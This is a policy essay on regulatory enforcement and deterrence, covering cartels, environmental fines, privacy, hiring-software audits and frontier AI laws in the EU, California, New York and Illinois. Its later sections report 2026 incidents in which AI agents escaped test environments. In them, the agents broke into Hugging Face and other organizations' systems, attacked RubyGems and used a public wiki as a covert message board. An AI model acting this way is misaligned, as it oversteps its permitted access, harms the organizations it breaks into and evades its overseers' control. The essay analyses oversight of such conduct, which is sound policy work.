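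In 2007 companies ranked criminal penalties and director disqualification as the top two sanctions, although no one had yet gone to prison under the cartel offense and no court had disqualified a director for breaking competition law. The first convictions came in 2008, when three men pleaded guilty under a deal with US prosecutors. The trial of four British Airways executives collapsed in 2010. Companies in the 2011 survey still ranked criminal penalties near the top.

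A ranking like this probably measures how bad each sanction would be, not how likely it is, because a manager asked about prison imagines being sent there. The answers also depend on who responds, since a manager can go to prison while shareholders pay the fine.

A Dutch survey from 2011 dealt with part of this problem by asking people to choose between pairs of detailed scenarios. *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017), a literature review from the OFT's successor, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that a personal fine raised the probability of compliance by 13 percentage points, and a large fine on the company raised it by about half as much. That fits Segerson and Tietenberg's argument that a fine on the firm works only if the firm can pass the pressure on to its managers.

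Lawyers ranked fines higher than companies did in both OFT studies. Stephan suggests that most large firms can absorb a fine and treat it as a cost. OSHA's press releases improved safety at neighboring workplaces, though only where unions were strong, which gives some support to the companies' fear of publicity. Private damages may have ranked last because British companies rarely faced such suits at the time. Employers in Illinois, which has a biometric law, might well have ranked them higher.

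Many companies told Deloitte that director disqualification would deter more if the authority used it. The CMA eventually used it, after several criminal cases had failed. *Director disqualification and the CMA* (Adkins and Beighton, 2018) describes a five-year ban in December 2016 and two shorter ones in April 2018. A court can disqualify a director who didn't know about the violation but ought to have known, so these cases are much easier to win than prosecutions.

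Before the first ban, Stephan expected the threat of disqualification to have several gaps. The authority would not seek to disqualify current directors of a company that had confessed in return for leniency, and it could not disqualify managers who weren't directors. A director close to retirement would lose little, and a company could reduce the loss with generous severance pay. The Institute of Directors told the OFT that disqualification had no deterrent effect, but it represents directors, the people who would be disqualified.

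### How many violations each case prevents

In both OFT studies, respondents also reported how many agreements companies had abandoned or significantly changed because of competition law. The researchers divided the total by the number of enforcement decisions in the same period.

| Who answered | Cartels dropped or changed per cartel decision | Other commercial agreements per decision |
|---|---|---|
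| Lawyers, 2007 | 4.6 (3.5 to 5.7) | 7.4 (3.9 to 10.9) |
| Companies, 2007 | 16 (9 to 24) | 29 (17 to 41) |
| Companies with over 200 staff, 2011 | 28 (16 to 41) | 40 (21 to 58) |

Margins of error are in brackets. The margins for companies in 2007 and 2011 overlap, so the apparent rise from 16 to 28 could be due to chance. Deloitte thought the lawyers' figures were lower because companies drop many plans without asking a lawyer.

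These ratios don't show how many more cartels one more decision would prevent. Suppose companies drop 80 cartels during a period with five decisions, a ratio of 16. If the authority had made ten decisions and companies had still dropped 80, the ratio would be 8, although the law would have deterred just as much.

The economist Cento Veljanovski made this criticism in 2014, along with several others that the CMA's review lists. The ratios count harmless agreements as successes, and some of the deterrence attributed to the OFT may come from fear of other authorities, such as the European Commission. The ratios also rely on answers from people who knew little about the law. In the 2011 survey, only about half of large companies called themselves fairly or very knowledgeable about its basics, and companies named ignorance of the law as the main reason for breaking it. The OFT paid for both studies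 and had an interest in high ratios.

The Dutch researchers asked 97 advisers, mostly lawyers, what their clients had done with plans that broke or might break competition law. Of 423 plans that clearly broke the law, clients abandoned 60% and carried out 27% without being detected. Clients were unsure whether another 879 plans were legal, and they dropped or changed 71% of those. The advisers thought that in 106 of these unclear cases the law had deterred an agreement that would have helped competition. The figures leave out companies that never asked for advice, and companies that want to fix prices have good reason to avoid asking.

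Measured effects on prices look smaller. The CMA's review describes a study of 288 South Korean industries in which prices were 3.4% to 6.3% lower in the year after an enforcement action, but earlier actions had no detectable effect. Part of that fall must come from the end of the cartel rather than from fear among other companies. In a London Economics experiment, 93 company representatives chose the cartel option less often when detection was likely, the sanction was high or the gain was small. Their choices fit Becker's condition, but they were not risking their jobs or freedom.

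### Whether companies remember other companies' penalties

General deterrence works only if companies hear about penalties against other firms and act on them. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) surveyed 233 American firms in eight industries. In each industry, at least one other company had recently received a severe penalty for breaking environmental law. Only 42% of the surveyed firms could identify that case, but 89% could identify some enforcement action against another firm, and 63% said they had taken some compliance-related action in response.

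The 63% is probably too high. A manager asked whether the company learned from someone else's punishment has an incentive to say yes, and "some action" could be as small as rereading a permit. The 42% is more reliable, because it's harder to bluff about the details of a case. It suggests that many firms don't calculate an expected penalty from particular cases. The researchers found more support for a vaguer kind of deterrence, in which companies know that enforcement exists and comply without tracking who was fined.

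Pollution records show a stronger response to fines than these memories suggest. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine on a paper mill reduced violations at mills across the state by about two-thirds the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one fined. One possible explanation is that mills watch their own state's regulator closely but take little notice of companies punished elsewhere.

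*Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* used hypothetical choices to test how environmental managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act respond to fines. The managers responded equally to a larger fine and a more likely one, which counts against the belief that the certainty of a penalty deters more than its severity. But in the scenarios they knew how likely a fine was, whereas in practice managers have to guess. Their own past penalties and their company's attitude to the environment also affected their answers.

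### What privacy officers credit

In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan asked the more open question of why companies protect personal data as they do. They interviewed chief privacy officers identified by their peers as industry leaders. The American officers pointed to the FTC's broad power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, and to state laws that make companies disclose data breaches. Disclosure exposes a company to both publicity and private lawsuits, so the officers' account doesn't separate the effects of the two.

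The researchers then extended the interviews to Germany, France, Spain and Britain. According to the publisher's summary of *Privacy on the Ground* (2015, paperback 2024), companies had the strongest privacy management in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, companies tended to set up compliance processes without building privacy into their work. On this account, detailed rules can lead companies to comply only on paper.

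The sample limits how far this result generalizes. Companies with respected privacy officers are probably better than average at protecting privacy, and officers are likely to describe their own jobs as influential. The interviews also predate the GDPR, which the EU was still debating when Bamberger and Mulligan published the European findings. Researchers who later counted trackers on websites found that strict national regulators made little difference to the number, but trackers are only a small part of what a privacy officer manages.

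### Auditors of hiring software

New York City's law on hiring software is also ambiguous, but there the ambiguity seems to have reduced compliance. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. Several said that clients could too easily decide that the law didn't cover them, and those who knew how the city had drafted it blamed lobbying by software vendors and large employers. American privacy law may work differently because the FTC decides whether a practice is unfair, which gives an unsure company a reason to be careful, while a New York employer decides for itself whether the hiring law applies.

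The interviews also suggest why clients cared about the results. Nine interviewees described the four-fifths rule from discrimination law as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients. If they are right, clients worried less about the city's fines than about an investigation or lawsuit under discrimination law. One auditor said clients went through "the stages of grief" over a bad result, from denial to acceptance.

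Vendors were often the obstacle because they usually hold the data, and auditors said that some withheld it or cited confidentiality agreements. One client with no data on applicants' sex assumed that half were women. These details are believable because they reflect badly on the auditors' own profession.

Groves and colleagues call enforcement a primary driver of compliance, which fits the 18 audits that *Null Compliance* found among 391 employers. But auditors gain customers when a city enforces an audit law, and some of the researchers had submitted comments on the city's rules. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part. One auditor said the law had prompted clients to think about responsible AI, which would be a real benefit, but that auditor had been paid to produce the audit report.

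### European companies that are waiting for an enforcer

The EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025, and held a workshop with 15 participants. Many member states had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

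Some companies were deliberately postponing full compliance until those authorities existed. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the hiring technology company Empion, complained that others ignored the law, so that "the ones who play by the rules are the ones who lose out". This accusation against rivals flatters her, so it is less credible than the admission of an unnamed industrial engineering company, which described its own debate over whether to exceed the requirements, wait, or do just enough to keep any penalty small.

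Other companies said they avoided high-risk products altogether, the largest change any of them reported. Some changed how they described a product so that it seemed to fall outside the strict rules, much as Earkick dropped therapy terms in Illinois. Customers had also begun to enforce the rules. Tiplu, a medical software company, reported tenders that required a product to comply with every present and future law, though the customers didn't seem to know what that would involve.

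The Act may mostly add paperwork for companies that already had a strict regulator. The online bank N26 estimated that one of the Act's main assessments overlapped by about 90% with what German banking rules already required. A bank has an interest in calling a new rule redundant, but a regulator could check the estimate by comparing the two sets of requirements.

The interviews took place only weeks before the European Commission proposed changes to the Act on 19 November 2025, which gave companies a strong reason to stress its costs. The German AI Association, a trade body, supported the study. Companies asked for later deadlines and for help before sanctions. They also warned that the Act would drive away investors and slow innovation, but they would have said the same in a lobbying meeting whether or not it was true. With only 15 interviews, the study can show that a response exists but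 not how common it is.

Michael Kolain, of a German digital rights group, argued instead that large technology companies were causing delays and then citing them as grounds for postponement. Jürgen Bering, of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organization, expected authorities to be too short of staff to bring many cases at first, so companies would get a period of leniency even without a formal postponement. He said a postponement would also prevent authorities from pursuing deliberate and very serious violations.

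## The enforcement record on frontier AI companies so far

The companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed were waiting for national authorities to start policing uses of AI such as hiring. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of the most advanced models, test those models and seek fines under the AI Act. California has regulated the same developers since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in 2027. No authority appears to have fined anyone under these four laws yet. The record so far consists of a few months of information requests, a serious incident that fell outside California's law, and several changes that companies made on their own.

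### Who can do what to a frontier company

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first quite different from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois's governor signed a third version on 6 July 2026 (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only a few companies may currently meet both thresholds, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

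| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety plans and audits only from January 2028 | August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Deadline for a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
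| Who seeks or imposes penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Heaviest sanction | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and recall of the model |

Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model before releasing it. The laws all define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about their risks.

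These laws hold companies to their own published plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow them. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Company lawyers also have a reason to keep the plans vague, since a company can't violate a commitment it hasn't made. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the largest developers, which can take in that much within minutes.

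Analysts disagree about how much disclosure achieves without stronger sanctions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that disclosure disciplines companies only when enforcement and performance standards back it up. It notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. Those examples are a demanding test, since a label can improve some people's diets without ending obesity. But the clinical trial registry's record supports the paper's point about enforcement.

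The AI Office has much broader powers. It can demand technical documents and, if they don't settle the matter, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering a measure, the AI Office will usually hold talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

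A recall would have much the same effect as suspending a permit, but developers don't need permission to launch a model. The AI Office therefore has to build its case while the model stays on sale, so the company benefits from delay.

### Europe's first requests

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes talks with companies as a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and that developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their additional duties.

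Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30, mostly companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports a similar explanation from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, who said the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. The first round may therefore have missed the companies with the most capable models. Informal talks can be quicker, but the fine for a misleading answer applies only to formal requests.

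The Commission then took a harder line with two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, after their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped test environments during the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's agents got into the systems of three organizations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By 9 October it had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

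OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said, "Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules". She said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

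By early December the Commission had not opened a formal case. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. More than four months had passed since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whereas the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash. The DMV had an easier job because the crash happened on a public street, there was video of it, and the DMV had run its permit system for years. The AI Office was using its powers for the first time and might have to defend every step in court.

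### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

The AI Act is hard to apply here because it exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. In October, lawyers questioned whether the Act covered the incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The outcome depends on when a company's duties begin. If they begin only when it offers a model in the EU, the Act doesn't cover an agent that escapes before then, however much damage the agent does.

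The Commission has some support for the view that duties start before release. Its own guidance says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But that is only a duty to notify, not to contain the model, and a company facing a fine of 3% of turnover would litigate the difference. The fines against Amazon in Luxembourg and OpenAI in Italy were annulled years after the conduct they punished. Binding commitments on how the companies contain their models might come sooner, because the Commission could accept them without proving a violation.

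Staffing may also slow enforcement. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can get help from elsewhere. By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The AI Act's scientific panel of outside experts held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which companies lost control of their models.

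Christoph argues that early enforcement can change companies' behavior before any fine. He says large platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission opened cases within months, but he offers no measurements. X is a counterexample, because the early case against it didn't lead it to assess Grok in its risk reports.

### An incident below California's threshold

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to KPMG's summary of the law, a critical safety incident includes a catastrophic risk that materializes, access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in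 that hurts nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage does not easily fit this definition unless the model deceived its developer.

OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones within days. The public learned of the episode because companies voluntarily disclosed it, although the law's main purpose is to give the state evidence of such dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, calls the law a critical first step and recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

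SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen lists what SB 53 left out:

- safety procedures before training begins
- yearly outside audits
- a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents
- the ability to shut a model down completely
- penalties set as a percentage of computing cost

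A shorter deadline would not have helped with an incident the law didn't cover. Safety procedures that apply before release might have helped, because the model that escaped was still in testing.

European law did prompt a report about another incident. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Regnier wouldn't say when the report had arrived. The timing matters because the Act requires companies to report without undue delay, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the public confirmation. Regnier also said such reports were "not just a tick-box", which expresses an official's hope that companies will do more than comply on paper.

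### Whistleblowers inside the labs

If an AI agent escapes during a test, the staff running the test may be the only people who see it. Whistleblower reports, the frontier AI equivalent of labor complaints, may therefore be more valuable than complaints in most industries.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally, and an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it and can recover legal fees. Illinois requires companies to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and to brief officers and directors every quarter. Staff in Illinois can also use the attorney general's hotline. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. In the EU, people who work with AI providers can report violations securely through a whistleblower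 tool.

Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticizes California's definition of a covered employee as ambiguous and says it leaves individuals to risk their livelihoods. An engineer who finds signs of a break-in while fixing an unrelated bug may not be covered. Even a covered employee may have to judge whether a danger is big enough, since the law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If the state decided that a real break-in fell below that threshold, an employee could reasonably worry that a near miss would too.

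Anonymity is also harder to preserve in a small team. If eight people knew about an incident, a manager who hears that someone reported it can probably guess who. Research on workplace injuries suggests that protection from dismissal improves safety even without additional inspectors, but the laws studied protected ordinary workers across whole states. Nobody has tested whether protecting a few specialists has the same effect.

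Rewards like those for health care whistleblowers would give staff a stronger reason to come forward. At California's maximum penalty of $1 million, a 30% share would be $300,000 per violation, which a well-paid AI researcher might not think worth losing a career over. Even a 15% share of a $1.5 billion fine would be $225 million. Rewards would therefore persuade people only where penalties are already large, and they would need safeguards against people who delay reporting a small problem until it brings a larger penalty.

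### Who pays the frontier auditor

Illinois is the only state to require outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's safety plan requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The law also sets detailed rules for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

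But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the plants they inspected often falsely reported compliance, until researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Illinois already charges large developers fees, and legislators could use such fees to pay auditors assigned by the state. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organizations are qualified to assess frontier models, and those that are may want other contracts from the same labs. Transformer calls outside evaluators the people best placed to oversee models because they don't face employees' conflicting incentives, but that is true only if their income doesn't depend on the company they evaluate.

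Even an honest auditor might miss the most important problem, which is that a company's tests may not detect an agent capable of escaping. An audit of compliance with the company's plan can show only that staff ran the promised tests. To check whether the tests would work, the auditor would have to attack the containment system, which is closer to what the AI Office and ENISA can do with direct access to a model. Public authorities that test models also don't depend on the company for future contracts.

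California nearly adopted a similar rule. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 required outside assessments, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law has no audit requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the law after industry lobbying. Illinois's audits may partly fill the gap, because the same few companies operate in both states and California's attorney general will be able to read the published audits.

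### Changes the companies made without a sanction

The costliest changes at frontier companies in 2026 came without a fine or a formal order.

| Date in 2026 | Incident or official step | What a company did |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI discloses it, and Anthropic and Meta disclose similar incidents days later |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin | |
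| 18 August | | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some training |
| 21 August | | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 11 September | The Commission mentions recalls | |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |
| 9 October | The Commission demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic | |
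| 30 November | | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks |

OpenAI described the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Both changes are to its systems rather than its documents, and they address the kind of failure that had just occurred. The new incident is the most direct explanation for the pause. The Commission's remark about recalls came nine days earlier and may have made OpenAI more cautious, but no public evidence connects it to the pause.

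Anthropic's delay has no such trigger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making a model's goals match its developers' intentions) and that no incident had prompted the decision. The Commission had sent Anthropic its request seven weeks before, and a formal case was possible. Anthropic may have wanted to look careful, or it may simply have been worried about its next model. The effect may be modest either way. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

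A company can't pause the training of a single model in Europe and continue it in California, so the test used for Grok, whether X changed its product only where a regulator had power, doesn't work here. Timing is the only evidence, and every date in the table falls within a few months of intense publicity. SB 53's penalties can't explain much, since California had said the law didn't require the Hugging Face incident to be reported. Stronger explanations are the shock of the incidents, the companies' concern for their reputations and the EU's new powers.

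The pauses differ from Cruise's suspension mainly in who decided when to restart. The DMV set conditions that Cruise had to meet, while OpenAI decided for itself after 11 days that it was safe to resume. Even a company that makes this judgment honestly can be under pressure from investors and rivals to make it quickly. If several labs pause at once, each falls less far behind the others, which is a practical reason for a regulator to impose pauses even on companies that want to stop.

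Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents and to maintain cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. Under OpenAI's definition, an incident would have to involve conduct that could both bypass another party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would presumably qualify, but agents using a public wiki to exchange messages probably would not.

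The hack was only part of the reason for the proposal. OpenAI had endorsed the common state framework as the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism", before Illinois's governor signed the third state law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company that has just had to build better containment also has a commercial interest in a law that makes its rivals build it. The proposal would still close a real gap, and a duty that all developers share is more likely to last than one company's resolution.

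### What carries over from other fields

The small number of frontier companies makes some parts of enforcement easier. A city that polices hiring software doesn't know which employers use it, while the AI Office can list every frontier developer and watch them all. Many firms in Thornton's survey hadn't heard of a severe penalty in their own industry, but a frontier lab's lawyers would almost certainly hear of a case against a direct competitor. California's yearly summaries of incident reports, due to begin in January 2027, will do less to spread such news because the state will anonymize and combine the reports, whereas OSHA's press releases worked by naming a company.

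With so few companies, each one also has leverage, because a recall would disrupt so many customers that a regulator might hesitate to order it. The Commission could more believably threaten to restrict a new version or a risky feature while leaving the older model available. The revenue at stake is a reason to use sanctions that grow with the business. Christoph notes that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet. However, the largest privacy fines in Ireland have gone unpaid for years.

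The biggest difference from the older evidence is that a frontier developer may use its strongest model internally for months before any customer sees it. The state laws require large developers to send officials a summary of their risk assessments for internal use every three months, but the company writes that summary itself. Outsiders may learn of incidents late. In September, researchers published details of an attack that OpenAI's agents had made in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A regulator that waits for a product launch will miss risks from internal use.

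Fast releases weaken any mechanism that takes years. If a company replaces its main model every four months, a 15-month investigation ends three or four models later, and an order to fix the original would accomplish little. Orders about procedures, such as how a company isolates models during tests, stay relevant longer. So do powers that authorities can use within days. The EU rules allow both, but so far the AI Office has only requested documents.

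The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). OpenAI and Anthropic sell there, so unlike Clearview they have European sales to lose. But a ban on those sales would not stop a company from training or using a model in the United States. A market can also lose access to a model for reasons other than safety. Cornelißen notes that US blocks on two Anthropic models in June showed how quickly a version can become unavailable to European developers.

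In the United States, enforcement depends on whether the state laws survive. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to limit "onerous and excessive" state AI rules, and the White House proposed a national framework the following March. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. In August, KPMG considered it unclear whether the federal government would challenge the frontier laws. New York's law might be the safest from a challenge, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, because it covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. That could help against a claim that the state is interfering with commerce in other states.

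Federal law could also replace the state laws with something similar or stronger. Dunne reports that on 4 June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft that would apply the state model nationally and add product safety rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer can meet some state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as those Illinois requires. If Congress overrode the state laws without setting an equivalent standard, it would remove the only frontier AI law that a US attorney general can enforce today. Companies that expect that outcome have less reason to invest in compliance now.

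### Could strict enforcement backfire?

Critics of the state laws argue that they harm innovation. Thierer warned Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that a patchwork of state rules would hurt the United States in its competition with China, and counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending nationwide. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* says detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and impose heavy compliance burdens. CCIA, a technology industry group, predicts that such laws will push innovation elsewhere.

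Some of these objections are weaker against the frontier laws. California, New York and Illinois share nearly the same definitions and core duties, so the patchwork is much smaller than a count of bills suggests. Companies can redact trade secrets, as CCIA acknowledges, and the $500 million revenue threshold spares small firms the heaviest requirements. Moving to another state wouldn't help a company that still wanted customers in these three. The paperwork costs little compared with what these companies spend on training. Stopping a release for months would cost far more, but no regulator has yet ordered that under these laws.

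A better argument for caution is that a frontier developer might withhold a model from hospitals or schools if the legal risk outweighed the income, as DuPont did with implant materials. It is much less likely to abandon its main business, so strict rules would probably reduce access in low-profit uses before they slowed frontier development.

Concealment is a more serious danger. If a law applies only after release, a developer can avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house longer, where it might still be dangerous. Extending the rules to training and testing, as OpenAI proposes, would remove that incentive. But companies would also have to report more of what only their own staff can see, and heavy penalties could make them reluctant to report it, just as tanker captains facing large fines stopped reporting spills.

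The European inquiry will be an early test of this. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents and now face possible cases, while a rival that kept quiet about a similar escape would face one only if someone found out. The lower penalty for self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell proposed would help only if the authorities could learn of unreported incidents from whistleblowers, organizations that agents break into, or tests on the models. The Commission could help by stating, before it sets any fine, how much a prompt and complete incident report would reduce it.
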